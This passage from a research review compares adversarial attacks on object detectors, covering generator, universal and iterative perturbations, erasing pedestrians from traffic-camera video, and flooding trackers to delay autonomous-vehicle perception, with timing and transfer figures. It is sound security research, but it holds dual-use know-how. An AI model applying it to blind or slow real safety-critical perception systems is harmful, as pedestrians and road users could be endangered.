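Here $X_m$ is the feature map at layer $m$, $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed during training, and $\circ$ multiplies the two maps entry by entry. Minimising this loss pulls the features towards a meaningless pattern. Wei and colleagues applied the loss to two layers in the middle of VGG16.

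The attention weight $A_m$ concentrates the disruption on objects. For each pixel, the attacker adds up the scores of all region proposals that cover it and divides the sum by 300, the total number of proposals. A pixel on a car covered by 60 proposals, each scoring 0.9, gets a weight of 54/300, or 0.18, while a pixel in the sky covered by three proposals, each scoring 0.1, gets a weight of 0.001.

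The class loss is specific to Faster R-CNN, but the feature loss acts on the VGG16 backbone, which SSD300 also uses. Wei and colleagues therefore expected that disrupting these shared features would harm both detectors.

They trained on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and used the weights from after six epochs, or about 30,000 image presentations. In Xie and colleagues' tests, DAG averaged 41 iterations per image on a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN. If each presentation takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector, the training uses about as many detector passes as DAG does on 730 images.

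### UEA against DAG

In the 2018 comparison, UEA and DAG both reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.70 to 0.05. On SSD300, DAG reduced mAP from 0.68 to 0.64, while UEA reduced it to 0.20. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image, excluding training, and DAG took 9.3 seconds.

Wei and colleagues write that DAG often needs 150 to 200 iterations. These were the upper limits in Xie and colleagues' paper, not typical values. The measured time of 9.3 seconds does not depend on this claim, but later papers have repeated the figure.

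Chow and colleagues re-tested UEA on Faster R-CNN and got a weaker result. UEA reduced mAP to 18.07%, compared with 3.56% for DAG and 2.64% for TOG. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) lists distortion and timing figures that appear to come from the same test. UEA's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 87 brightness levels, compared with 0.024, or 6 levels, for DAG. UEA took 0.17 seconds per image and DAG took 7.99, so UEA was 47 times as fast rather than 930 times.

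The difference in distortion also matters for interpreting the SSD300 result. DAG's very small perturbations may be too weak to affect a second detector much, whereas UEA's are much larger. If UEA's perturbations were as large in the original experiment as in the re-test, part of its advantage on SSD300 came from their size.

### The generator or the feature loss?

Unlike DAG, UEA uses a generator and a feature loss. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues trained a generator with the class loss but no feature loss. This generator still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300, so a generator alone was not enough for good transfer.

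Li, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran the reverse experiment in *TransRPN*, using a feature loss and no generator. Their attack runs the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN and changes the image so that three feature maps differ as much as possible from those of the original. It takes up to 20 steps of one brightness level each, with a total budget of 15 levels. They tested it on the same implementations of Faster R-CNN and SSD300 that Wei and colleagues had used.

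| Attack | How it makes the perturbation | Loss | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DAG | Iteration | Class | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| UEA | Generator | Class and feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| TransRPN | Iteration | Feature | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Compared with DAG, UEA reduced mAP on SSD300 by a further 0.44 and TransRPN by a further 0.38. TransRPN, an iterative attack with a feature loss and no generator, thus achieved 86% of UEA's improvement over DAG. The remaining 0.06 could come from UEA's generator, attention weights or larger perturbations.

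Li and colleagues also varied the loss while keeping the iterative procedure and the VGG16 surrogate fixed. On COCO images, an SSD with a VGG16 backbone scored 0.41 without an attack. Attacking with a loss that lowered the proposals' confidence reduced the score to 0.34, and attacking with the feature loss reduced it to 0.06.

The shared backbone matters less than one might expect. The next table, also from COCO, shows how well the feature attack transferred from two surrogates.

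| Victim | mAP without attack | VGG16 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With the VGG16 surrogate, the SSD with a VGG16 backbone lost 85% of its mAP and the SSD with ResNet-50 lost 62%, so sharing a backbone may have helped. But YOLOv3, which has a different backbone, lost 88%. When both surrogate and victim used ResNet-50, the victim lost only 26%. VGG16 seems to be a good surrogate in general, perhaps because ResNet's shortcut connections between layers make its gradients less useful against other networks, as Li and colleagues suggest.

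UEA's result on SSD300 is therefore mainly evidence for feature losses computed on VGG16. A direct test of the generator would compare it with an iterative attack that uses the same loss, surrogate and budget. The experiments by Wei and Li and their colleagues are close to this test but change at least two of these factors at once.

According to Li and colleagues, UEA's generator is also limited to one output size, so an attacker cannot use its 300-by-300-pixel images directly on a detector that expects 512 by 512. An iterative attack starts from the original image and can keep its size.

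### The training cost of universal TOG

Chow and colleagues' universal version of TOG aims to make objects vanish. For each training image, the attacker computes a small change that moves the detector's output towards an empty list of boxes, adds it to the perturbation built up so far and clips the total to the budget. Chow and colleagues made 50 passes through 12,800 images, with the same budget of 0.031 as in their per-image attacks.

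The table compares it with the per-image vanishing attack. The last column divides the universal attack's drop in mAP by the per-image attack's.

| Detector and dataset | mAP without attack, % | Universal | Per-image vanishing | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.43 | 14.16 | 0.31 | 83% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.51 | 20.44 | 0.58 | 72% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 31.80 | 5.58 | 64% |
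| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 46.17 | 9.90 | 48% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.89 | 12.73 | 0.51 | 78% |

One fixed pattern thus caused most of the damage that a ten-step attack did to YOLOv3 and about half of the damage it did to SSD512. Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because adding the pattern to an image requires no access to the detector. But they trained each pattern on the detector it later attacked, which requires access to that detector's weights.

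For YOLOv3 with MobileNet, training took 8 hours. Attacking an image then took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the per-image attack. The saved time repays the training after

$$\frac{8 \times 3600}{0.37 - 0.00136} \approx 78{,}000 \text{ images}$$

Counting gradients gives a similar answer. Training processed 640,000 images (12,800 images 50 times), and the per-image attack takes at most ten steps, so it would have to run on at least 64,000 images to need as many gradients as training did. Running the per-image attack on the whole VOC test set of 4,952 images takes about half an hour, so in a laboratory test of that size, training would take far more time than it saved.

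Compared with a single-step attack, the training saves time only after many more images. If one step took a tenth of the ten-step time, or 0.037 seconds, the attacker would need about 800,000 images to recover the 8 hours of training. If the defender replaces the detector and the old pattern no longer works, the attacker has to train again and recover that time too. *TrackFlood* (2026), which applies universal perturbations to live video, trains a separate one for each detector.

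All these figures are based on the assumption that the attacks are interchangeable, but mAP was 20.44% under the universal attack and 0.58% under the per-image attack. An attacker who needs nearly every object to disappear would not achieve that with the universal pattern, no matter how many images it was applied to.

A universal pattern might transfer better than a per-image perturbation because it has to work on many images and so cannot depend on the details of one. Chow and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence for this. They computed attacks on SSD300 for one picture of a person on a bicycle and ran the perturbed images through three other detectors. The universal attack affected all three, while the per-image vanishing and fabrication attacks failed on YOLOv3 with Darknet-53.

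### Does iteration overfit the surrogate?

If extra steps exploit features specific to the surrogate model, they could make a perturbation stronger against that model but weaker against others. A single-pass attack would then have an advantage whenever the attacker cannot access the victim model's gradients.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reported this effect in image classifiers. Its attacks on Inception-v3 used 1 to 10 iterations and a budget of 16. With more iterations, success against other networks gradually fell for plain iterative FGSM but stayed high for a version with momentum. Momentum adds the accumulated earlier gradients to each new one to keep the direction more stable.

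Later results on classifiers are mixed. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that running 50 iterations instead of 10 raised success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%. On defended models, the success of one attack with momentum rose and then fell with more iterations. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, ran targeted attacks for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40 and found that most benefited. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested attacks on real computer-vision services, reports that single-step algorithms did better than iterative ones. Overfitting evidently depends on the attack and the victim, and momentum can prevent at least some of it.

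Li and colleagues partly tested whether more iterations cause overfitting in attacks on detectors. They ran TransRPN against nine detectors with limits of 5 to 30 iterations. The victims' mAP fell as the limit rose and levelled off at about 20 iterations, with no sign of overfitting. But each step changed a pixel by at most one level, so the five-step perturbations were also smaller than the others.

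Their test of step sizes avoids this problem. They varied the step from 0.2 to 2 levels and removed the limit on iterations, so every run used its full budget of 15 levels. This takes about 8 iterations with the largest step and about 75 with the smallest. The victims' mAP was stable across this range, so for this attack, which uses momentum and a feature loss, a ninefold increase in iterations neither helped nor harmed transfer. They did not test a single step of 15 levels, which might have transferred just as well.

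### Transfer to transformer detectors

UEA's transfer test used two convolutional detectors from 2015. Yahn and colleagues compare attacks on two newer victims, DETR and a detector with a Swin transformer backbone. Most of the figures below come from a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, who proposed GHFD, an iterative attack on feature maps. The surrogate was a Faster R-CNN. AFOG, Yahn and colleagues' attack, has white-box access to the victim.

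| Attack | Access | DETR mAP, % | Swin mAP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| UEA | Surrogate | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| DAG | Surrogate | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| RAD | Surrogate | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| GHFD | Surrogate | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| AFOG | Victim | 4.1 | 7.3 |

UEA and DAG were almost equally weak against DETR and Swin. Each reduced DETR's mAP by about a third and Swin's by about a tenth. These drops are measured from no-attack scores in Yahn and colleagues' tests, which may not match Wang's setup exactly. UEA had a large advantage over DAG on SSD300, but not on these two detectors.

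This UEA may not have been a single-pass attack. The comparison lists it with 50 iterations, the same number as DAG and GHFD, but a trained generator needs only one pass. Either the number is a general setting that does not apply to UEA, or Wang and colleagues optimised UEA's loss separately for each image. In the second case, the result would not be evidence about trained generators.

Winter and colleagues found even weaker transfer to DINO, a newer transformer detector with a Swin backbone. The table gives the relative drop in mAP, in per cent, for some of their tests.

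| Attack | Computed on | YOLOv3 | DETR | YOLOX | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, $\epsilon = 30$ | YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 92.1 | 54.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon = 30$ | YOLOv3 | 74.5 | 53.9 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| OSFD | YOLOv3 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| OSFD | Mask R-CNN with Swin | 67.3 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 40.2 |
| Phantom Sponges (universal) | YOLOv3 | 16.0 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 2.3 |

These failures are stronger evidence against transfer in general than against single-pass attacks. CAA and EBAD optimise every image separately and still removed less than 5% of DINO's mAP. The universal attack, Phantom Sponges, was weak on every detector because it tries to preserve real detections, but it was no weaker when transferred from YOLOv3 to DETR or YOLOX. On YOLOX it did more damage than either CAA or EBAD. These results give no reason to think universal perturbations transfer worse than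 per-image ones, but they do not show that universal perturbations transfer better, because the attacks had different budgets and goals.

Iterative attacks can transfer poorly even between implementations of the same detector. Winter and colleagues computed untargeted TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 implementation from the original TOG code, and its mAP fell from 78.72% to 1.88%. The same perturbed images lowered the mAP of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84% to 59.47%.

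Transformers are also vulnerable to attack. AFOG reduced the scores of both its transformer victims to single figures in ten steps, and the score of DETR, which combines a transformer with a convolutional ResNet-50 backbone, fell by about 90% under OSFD. The similarity between surrogate and victim seems to matter more than whether the victim is a transformer. OSFD did the most damage to DINO when the surrogate also had a Swin backbone. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that perturbations transfer between models with similar architectures, even if one detects objects and the other outlines them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* reports good transfer within the DETR family and limited transfer beyond it.

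Attack success also depends on the direction of transfer. *AdvSerial* (2026) optimised visible patches to hide pedestrians. Patches made on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, in 16% to 62% of cases, compared with about 74% in the other direction. UEA's generator learned from a convolutional surrogate, so transfer to transformer detectors would be the less favourable direction if the same pattern held for small perturbations.

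An attacker can overcome much of this difficulty by using feedback from the victim, which a generator that makes only one perturbation does not receive. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack computed on two surrogates made objects vanish from RetinaNet in 27% of cases at the first attempt. The attacker then adjusted the weight of each surrogate according to the victim's output, and success rose to 81% after an average of 8.5 queries. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded against Deformable DETR in 99% of cases after about two queries.

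Even the more successful transfer tests may overstate how well attacks transfer. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most researchers assume the attacker knows the victim's training data and list of labels. UEA was tested under this assumption, with its generator, surrogate and victim all trained on PASCAL VOC images.

### Newer generators

UEA is the only whole-image generator attack in the surveys by Nguyen et al. and Winter et al. Later work on generators has mostly dealt with classifiers. *GAMA* (2022) trains a generator for scenes with several objects and tests transfer to detectors, among other tasks, with a perturbation budget of 10. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, has only a short passage on detectors.

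Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAR-AdvGAN* that making a perturbation in one pass leaves much of a generator's potential unused, so their network repeatedly refines its own output. It still produced up to 335.5 images per second against the Inception-v3 classifier, faster than the gradient-based attacks they compared it with. An attacker can therefore iterate without computing gradients at attack time, since each repetition requires only another pass through the generator.

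The most relevant recent generator for detectors makes visible patches. *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network that generates a patch to suit the current scene in 12 milliseconds. Across several detectors, including DETR, the patches reduced average precision by 58.8% on average, 2.07 times the reduction from patches that stay the same in every scene. This suggests that adapting to the image can make an attack much stronger even without iteration, although a visible patch can change the pixels it covers far more than a perturbation limited to a few brightness levels.

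Hu and colleagues also explain why such generators are hard to train. Training randomly varies the simulated scene to prepare the patches for real conditions, and this variation makes the gradients noisy. They divide each gradient into a part that depends on the scene and a part that does not. If the scene-independent part dominates, the generator learns to ignore its input and produces the same patch every time, which is in effect a universal perturbation despite the extra computation a generator requires. To prevent this, they add a reconstruction task that forces the generator to keep information about the scene while it learns to attack.

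## Attacks that use one forward pass and no gradient

Trained generators and universal perturbations need little computation during an attack because they rely on many gradients computed beforehand. A forward-only attack uses no gradients at all. The attacker runs a detector once and uses the result to change the image. Published examples are scarce, but a detailed one from August 2026 erases the object from the image instead of disguising it.

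### What one pass reveals

The attacker learns at least where the detector found objects and what labels it gave them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks "decision-based" if they use only labels and "score-based" if they also use confidence scores. Scores help the attacker choose a target, since a box that scores 0.27 is probably easier to push below a threshold of 0.25 than one that scores 0.95. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the internal feature maps and see which parts of the image activated the network most.

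None of this shows whether a particular pixel should become brighter or darker, and the box does not even show which pixels matter. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough on their own to produce a detection. For about 62% of a YOLO model's detections, that set lay at least partly outside the box.

A modified forward pass can reveal slightly more. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes forward-mode differentiation, in which the user picks one direction of change and a single run returns both the output and its exact slope in that direction. The three-pixel detector from the first section shows how little this tells an attacker. Its raw score is

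$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 0.2$$

and starts at 0.3. If the attacker asks about brightening all three pixels, the slope is $2 - 3 + 1 = 0$, which is no help. If the attacker asks about brightening the first two and darkening the third, the slope is $-2$. A step of 0.1 then lowers $z$ to 0.1, and the detector still reports the object. The best direction has a slope of $-6$, but the attacker would have to guess it before the run.

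Guessing the signs at random has almost no effect on a large image, as the first section showed, but guesses that are right more often than chance can help. In a linear score whose weights all have the same size, an attacker who gets a share $p$ of the signs right achieves $2p - 1$ of the full effect, so getting 60% right achieves a fifth of it. Testing each input value separately would reveal all the signs, but this would take 270,000 further passes for a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels.

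### Removing pedestrians from video

An attacker who erases the object needs its location but not these signs. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from fixed traffic camera footage. A detector locates the people in a frame, and the attack covers them with background from earlier frames and smooths the edges. It uses no second neural network and no backward pass, but the attacker needs access to the video before it reaches the victim.

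Hasan and colleagues tested the attack on 191 daytime frames from 28 videos of an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina, each at two resolutions. They ran it with YOLO26 and with a Faster R-CNN, and tested each detector on the frames altered using that detector's own boxes. On YOLO26, pedestrian detections fell by 97.6% at 1280 by 720 pixels and by 91.2% at 1920 by 1080. A frame counted as a success only if the detector no longer found any pedestrian in it, which happened in 94.5% of the attacked frames at the lower resolution and 89.0% at the higher. At the higher resolution, YOLO26 found more people before the attack, and for some of them no earlier frame showed the background clearly.

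These success rates leave out frames in which the detector found nobody and frames with no clean background available. The percentages match 154 and 145 successes out of 163 frames, so the calculation apparently excluded 28 frames. If all 28 had contained a pedestrian the attack could not remove, the rates would be 81% and 76%.

On Faster R-CNN, detections fell by about 87% and the attack succeeded in 71% to 75% of frames. Part of this gap arose because Faster R-CNN often mistook pieces of background for people, and replacing background with the same background left those false detections in place.

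The image-quality figures are also easy to misread. With YOLO26, the altered frames had a PSNR of about 40 dB, compared with about 33 dB for the TOG images in Nguyen and colleagues' test. By this measure, erasing a person distorts an image less than adding faint noise to all of it. The whole-frame PSNR is high because the replaced boxes are small. Inside them, the PSNR was only about 15.6 dB, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 42 brightness levels. The two values imply that the boxes covered roughly a third of one per cent of the frame.

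Three publicly available models for spotting manipulated images did little better than chance, with accuracies of about 0.50 to 0.55 on an even mix of original and altered frames. Hasan and colleagues suggest that simple visual inspection may also miss some altered frames, but they did not test this with human viewers. In a study with 346 human participants, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that none of six attacks that change an image's colours or content produced imperceptible results.

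The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, too slow to keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second. With YOLO26, finding the pedestrians took 0.036 to 0.046 seconds and rebuilding the frame took 0.038 to 0.052 seconds. Faster R-CNN took about twice as long to find the pedestrians, so the attack's speed depends heavily on the detector, even though the detector runs only once per frame.

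### Is removal an adversarial perturbation?

Hasan and colleagues' altered images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition in detector research. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes an adversarial example as the original image plus a perturbation chosen from a permitted set to maximise the attacker's objective. Hasan and colleagues set no limit on how much a pixel may change, and an average change of 42 levels inside the boxes would be several times the common budget of 8.

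Size alone does not settle the matter, since adversarial patches are plainly visible and researchers still count them. The more important difference is that a person who wears a patch remains in the picture. In NIST's description of adversarial images, humans still recognise the original class after the change. Fazlija and colleagues keep this requirement even for "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which have no pixel budget. Their definition has three conditions:

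- Humans give the altered image the same label as the original.
- The model gives it a different label from the one humans give.
- Humans do not rate it as noticeably more modified than the original, within a set tolerance.

These conditions were written for classifiers, but they extend easily to a single pedestrian. After the pedestrian is removed, a human viewer sees an empty crossing and the detector detects no pedestrian, so the attack fails the first two conditions, though it might meet the third.

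*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a much broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Whether this case meets even that definition is arguable, because the detector's answer is correct for the frame but doesn't match the actual street. The case fits better in the paper's classification of attackers, which includes those who may submit any input that looks real to a human, whether or not it preserves the original content. A convincing image of an empty crossing would qualify.

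The two kinds of attack can reasonably be studied together, because a pedestrian whom the system misses is in the same danger either way, and adding faint noise to a live video feed requires much the same access as erasing people from it. But Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker has an easier route that requires no labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be overlooking something important about the system's security. Object removal is such a route, and a more robust detector would not help against it, since the altered frame contains no person to find. Hasan and colleagues propose cryptographic checks on the frames and comparisons with other sensors, which address the tampering itself.

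The success rates of these attacks are therefore evidence about the security of video feeds, but they provide very little evidence about whether one forward pass is enough to find a small perturbation that hides a visible person from the detector.

### Avoiding gradients by querying repeatedly

Many black-box attacks leave the object in view and use no gradients, but they query the model repeatedly to make up for the missing information. NIST reports that recent methods can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. When changing part of an image lowers the model's score, the attacker learns that the change helps, and can combine the results of hundreds of such trials into a useful perturbation.

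*Out-of-the-box* presents BlackCAtt, an attack that uses most of its queries before it perturbs the image. It first covers parts of the image and checks whether the object is still detected, to find a set of pixels sufficient to cause the detection. This takes about 2,125 model calls per image. The attack then changes only pixels in that set. The basic version uses only the detector's labels and boxes, while a stronger version also uses its scores.

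Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared the stronger version with Sparse-RS, a random-search attack, on images in which a small YOLOv11 model detected exactly one object. Each attack could change at most 0.5% of an image's values. The BlackCAtt counts below exclude the 2,125 calls.

| Goal | Sparse-RS, average queries | Sparse-RS, success | BlackCAtt, average queries | BlackCAtt, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
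| Remove the detection | 432 | 76.9% | 133 | 58.2% |
| Change its label | 930 | 5.6% | 204 | 4.6% |
| Add a false detection | 104 | 88.2% | 56 | 65.3% |

BlackCAtt uses fewer calls than Sparse-RS only if its preparation is excluded. With preparation included, removal alone takes about 2,260 calls, against 432 for Sparse-RS. The attacker can reuse the pixel set for all three goals, but the combined total is still about 2,520 calls against 1,470. The preparation does make the change less visible. For removal, the average LPIPS score was 0.07 with BlackCAtt and 0.24 with Sparse-RS.

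All these averages are probably too low, because they seem to cover only successful attempts. Sparse-RS failed to remove 23% of the detections. If those attempts had run to the limit of 3,500 iterations, they alone would have raised its average above 800.

Scenes with several objects were much harder. In a small test on 200 such images, removal succeeded in 13% of cases with Sparse-RS and 16% with BlackCAtt. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. On RT-DETR, a transformer detector, BlackCAtt added a false object in 90% of cases, using about 6 queries on average, but removed the real object in only about 17%. This fits the earlier point that an attacker can invent an object by raising the score of a single background candidate.

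### How close the tests come to a forward-only perturbation

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also ran tests they call single-step, which use one model call and no refinement. They blurred the pixels that BlackCAtt had identified, added noise to them, shifted them or changed their values. On YOLO, blurring the identified pixels inside the box removed 1,241 detections, or 23% if the total was the 5,437 images that the paper lists for this model. Adding noise removed 865, or 16% of the same total. None of the four changes removed more than 18 of RT-DETR's 2,717 detections.

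The percentages in the paper's text are lower than these counts imply. For changes inside the box on YOLO, the text gives a removal rate of 7.8%, but the counts for the four changes average 13.5% of 5,437. These tests are not forward-only attacks, because the pixels came from the 2,125 earlier calls.

A baseline from the same paper comes closer. It adds noise in a band around the object's box, so the attacker needs to know only where the object is, which a single forward pass could reveal. With LPIPS capped at 0.05, this removed 9.96% of YOLO's detections, while noise spread over the whole image removed 0.29%. The comparison suggests that knowing the location alone helps an attacker considerably.

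The experiment probably overstates the effect of confining noise to a narrow band. Such noise can be stronger than noise across the whole image before it reaches the same LPIPS limit, so the band may have contained larger pixel changes. The experiment also searched over several noise strengths, and an attacker with only one pass could not check which worked.

Another approach is to predict the input gradient from features computed in the forward pass. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models, which made attacks faster but usually less successful. The paper has no experiment on detectors, and a literature search in December 2026, with five queries to a preprint server and one to the web, found no such test elsewhere. The search did not cover generators that take a detector's boxes or features as input.

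### What remains to be measured

Researchers could answer the main open questions with detectors and datasets that they already use.

- How far does a forward-only attack lower mAP when no pixel may change by more than 8 levels and every object stays visible? Hasan and colleagues set no pixel budget, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues limited other measures of distortion. A proper test would allow one detector pass per image and report any training separately.
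- How much better is the attack than random noise of the same size? One FGSM step with the same budget would give an upper reference point. If noise left a detector with an mAP of 50%, FGSM left it with 20% and the forward-only attack with 44%, the attack would have closed a fifth of the gap. A result close to zero would mean that the forward pass had contributed almost nothing.
- Does the attack work on transformer detectors? The object-removal study included none. DETR is clearly vulnerable to the gradient attack by Yahn and colleagues, so a weak forward-only result on it could not simply mean that the model resists all small perturbations. Any comparison with YOLO should also take confidence into account. In the BlackCAtt experiments, 84% of RT-DETR's detections scored above 0.91, compared with 24% of YOLO's, and this alone could make them harder to remove.
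- Do boxes from one detector help against another? In the pedestrian study, this would only require running Faster R-CNN on the frames altered with YOLO26's boxes, and the reverse. For small perturbations, it would show whether the attacker needs to run the victim at all.

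## Timing on video and embedded hardware

A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33.3 ms. To keep up, the detector and any step that alters the image beforehand must together finish within that time. The number of passes an attack needs therefore affects whether it can run on live video or only on footage the attacker has prepared in advance.

### The budget for one frame

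Let $f$ be the time of one forward pass, and assume that a backward pass takes twice as long. This ratio is a rule of thumb, and the true value varies with the model and the software. Each gradient step then costs $3f$, and the victim's own run on the finished image adds another $f$, so an attack with $k$ steps takes

$$T(k) = (3k + 1)\,f$$

Jocher and colleagues list forward times of 2.5 to 3.5 ms for recent small detectors on a T4, a data-centre graphics processor. The table uses 3 ms for a small detector and 14 ms for RT-DETR-l, a larger transformer detector. The 14 ms figure is an estimate from the timings *TrackFlood* reports on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles.

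| Work on one frame | Time | $f$ = 3 ms | $f$ = 14 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim alone, or with a universal perturbation | $f$ | 3 ms | 14 ms |
| Forward-only attack | $2f$ | 6 ms | 28 ms |
| 1 gradient step | $4f$ | 12 ms | 56 ms |
| 10 gradient steps | $31f$ | 93 ms | 434 ms |
| 200 gradient steps | $601f$ | 1.8 s | 8.4 s |

On the small detector, at most three gradient steps fit into the 33.3 ms frame interval. Ten steps take almost three intervals, and 200 take 54. On the larger detector, even one step takes too long, although a forward-only attack would just fit. Xu, Zhu and Wang measured a minute or more per image for some iterative attacks, which is at least 1,800 frames at this rate.

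Running the attack and the victim on separate machines helps only a little. They can work on different frames at the same time, so the attack alone has to stay under 33.3 ms. On the small detector, that still allows only three steps, and every frame reaches the victim late.

The calculation probably underestimates the attacker's time, because the forward times come from TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks quickly, which does not compute input gradients. *TrackFlood* optimised its perturbations in PyTorch, a general framework, and used TensorRT to time the victim and count its detections. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that TensorRT runs a small YOLO26 model substantially faster than PyTorch does on a Jetson board, so a gradient step on such a board is likely to take more than 9 ms.

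Steps other than inference also use up the time available for each frame. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a YOLO model on an older Jetson Nano needed 47.8 ms for inference, but the whole frame took 101.4 ms, including image decoding and preparation. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports a median of 9.7 ms per frame on the faster AGX Orin, with the images already in memory. At 30 frames per second, that would leave about 24 ms per frame.

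### Gradient steps on live video

*Adversarial Detection* (2022) describes an attack that makes YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 output detections at places the attacker chooses. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, one iteration took 41 ms, ten took 410 ms and twenty took 780 ms. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of iterations, as the formula assumes, so 200 iterations would take about 8 seconds. With one iteration per frame, the attack can process 24 frames per second, slightly too few for a 30-frame-per-second camera.

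On still images, the attack needed an average of 7.5 iterations (306 ms) to create one false box when it could change a 64-by-64-pixel area, and 4.4 iterations (180 ms) when it could change a 128-by-128-pixel area. In either case, several video frames would pass before the first false object appeared.

On video, the attacker can spread this computation across frames. Successive frames are usually similar, so the attacker can start from the previous frame's perturbation and take one more step. After ten frames, the perturbation has received ten gradient steps. The attack is iterative because new gradients keep refining the same perturbation, but it needs only as much computation per frame as a single-step attack. It presumably works less well when the scene changes quickly, because the earlier steps were computed for images that no longer resemble the current one.

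Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) recommend the same shortcut in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*. *Adversarial Detection* supports it with a demonstration that ran at nearly real-time speed on a laptop processor. Neither paper gives a success rate for it on moving video.

The two papers also show that whether an attack counts as "real-time" depends on the camera's frame rate. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström's attack on individual images processed 12.4 frames per second, which they call real-time because they compare it with a driving dataset recorded at 10 frames per second. It would need to be 2.4 times faster to keep up with a camera recording at 30 frames per second.

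### Flooding the tracker

The attack in *TrackFlood* tries to delay a perception system's output rather than hide objects from it. A system that finds every pedestrian but reports them 150 ms late could have a perfect mAP, and the vehicle could still fail to brake in time.

Detectors without NMS take the same time whatever the image contains, but many systems pass their boxes to a tracker, which matches them to the objects it is already following. With $T$ tracks and $D$ detections, the tracker compares up to $TD$ pairs. False detections raise $D$ in the current frame, and those that become tracks raise $T$ in later frames.

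The attack increases a smooth version of the detection count:

$$L_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i \sigma\big(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of candidate $i$, 0.25 is the detection threshold and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A candidate at 0.05 contributes almost nothing, while one at 0.90 contributes almost 1. A second term rewards false boxes that are far apart, because nearby boxes may become a single track. This loss was less effective against RT-DETR, which has only 300 candidates, so there the attack pushes each candidate's confidence above the threshold separately.

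The version that optimises each frame uses 40 gradient steps on YOLO models and 60 on RT-DETR, with a budget of 8/255. *TrackFlood* does not report how long these perturbations take to compute. At the step times assumed above, they would take about 0.4 seconds per frame on YOLO models and 2.5 seconds on RT-DETR, far too long for live use.

The universal version avoids this overhead. The researchers trained each detector's perturbation on recorded driving scenes from KITTI and added it to 593 other frames. The table gives the values without and with the attack, measured with the ByteTrack tracker on the Jetson AGX Orin.

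| Detector | Detections per frame | Active tracks | Tracker time, ms | Detector and tracker together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 6.0 / 9.1 | 2.5 / 6.1 | 2.35 / 2.93 | 1.11 times as long |
| YOLOv10-n | 5.9 / 14.2 | 2.3 / 9.1 | 2.26 / 3.60 | 1.24 times as long |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 / 65.4 | 7.8 / 28.8 | 3.06 / 6.80 | 1.22 times as long |

On YOLOv10, the tracker took only 1.3 ms longer, although the number of possible pairs rose almost tenfold. Even on RT-DETR, it took only 3.7 ms longer. With ByteTrack, no frame missed the 33 ms deadline at this budget.

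Larger budgets did cause missed deadlines. At 16/255, YOLO26 with another tracker, OC-SORT, missed the deadline on 69% of frames. At 32/255, YOLOv10 with OC-SORT took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline. That budget is four times the usual one, and the perturbation is probably much easier to see.

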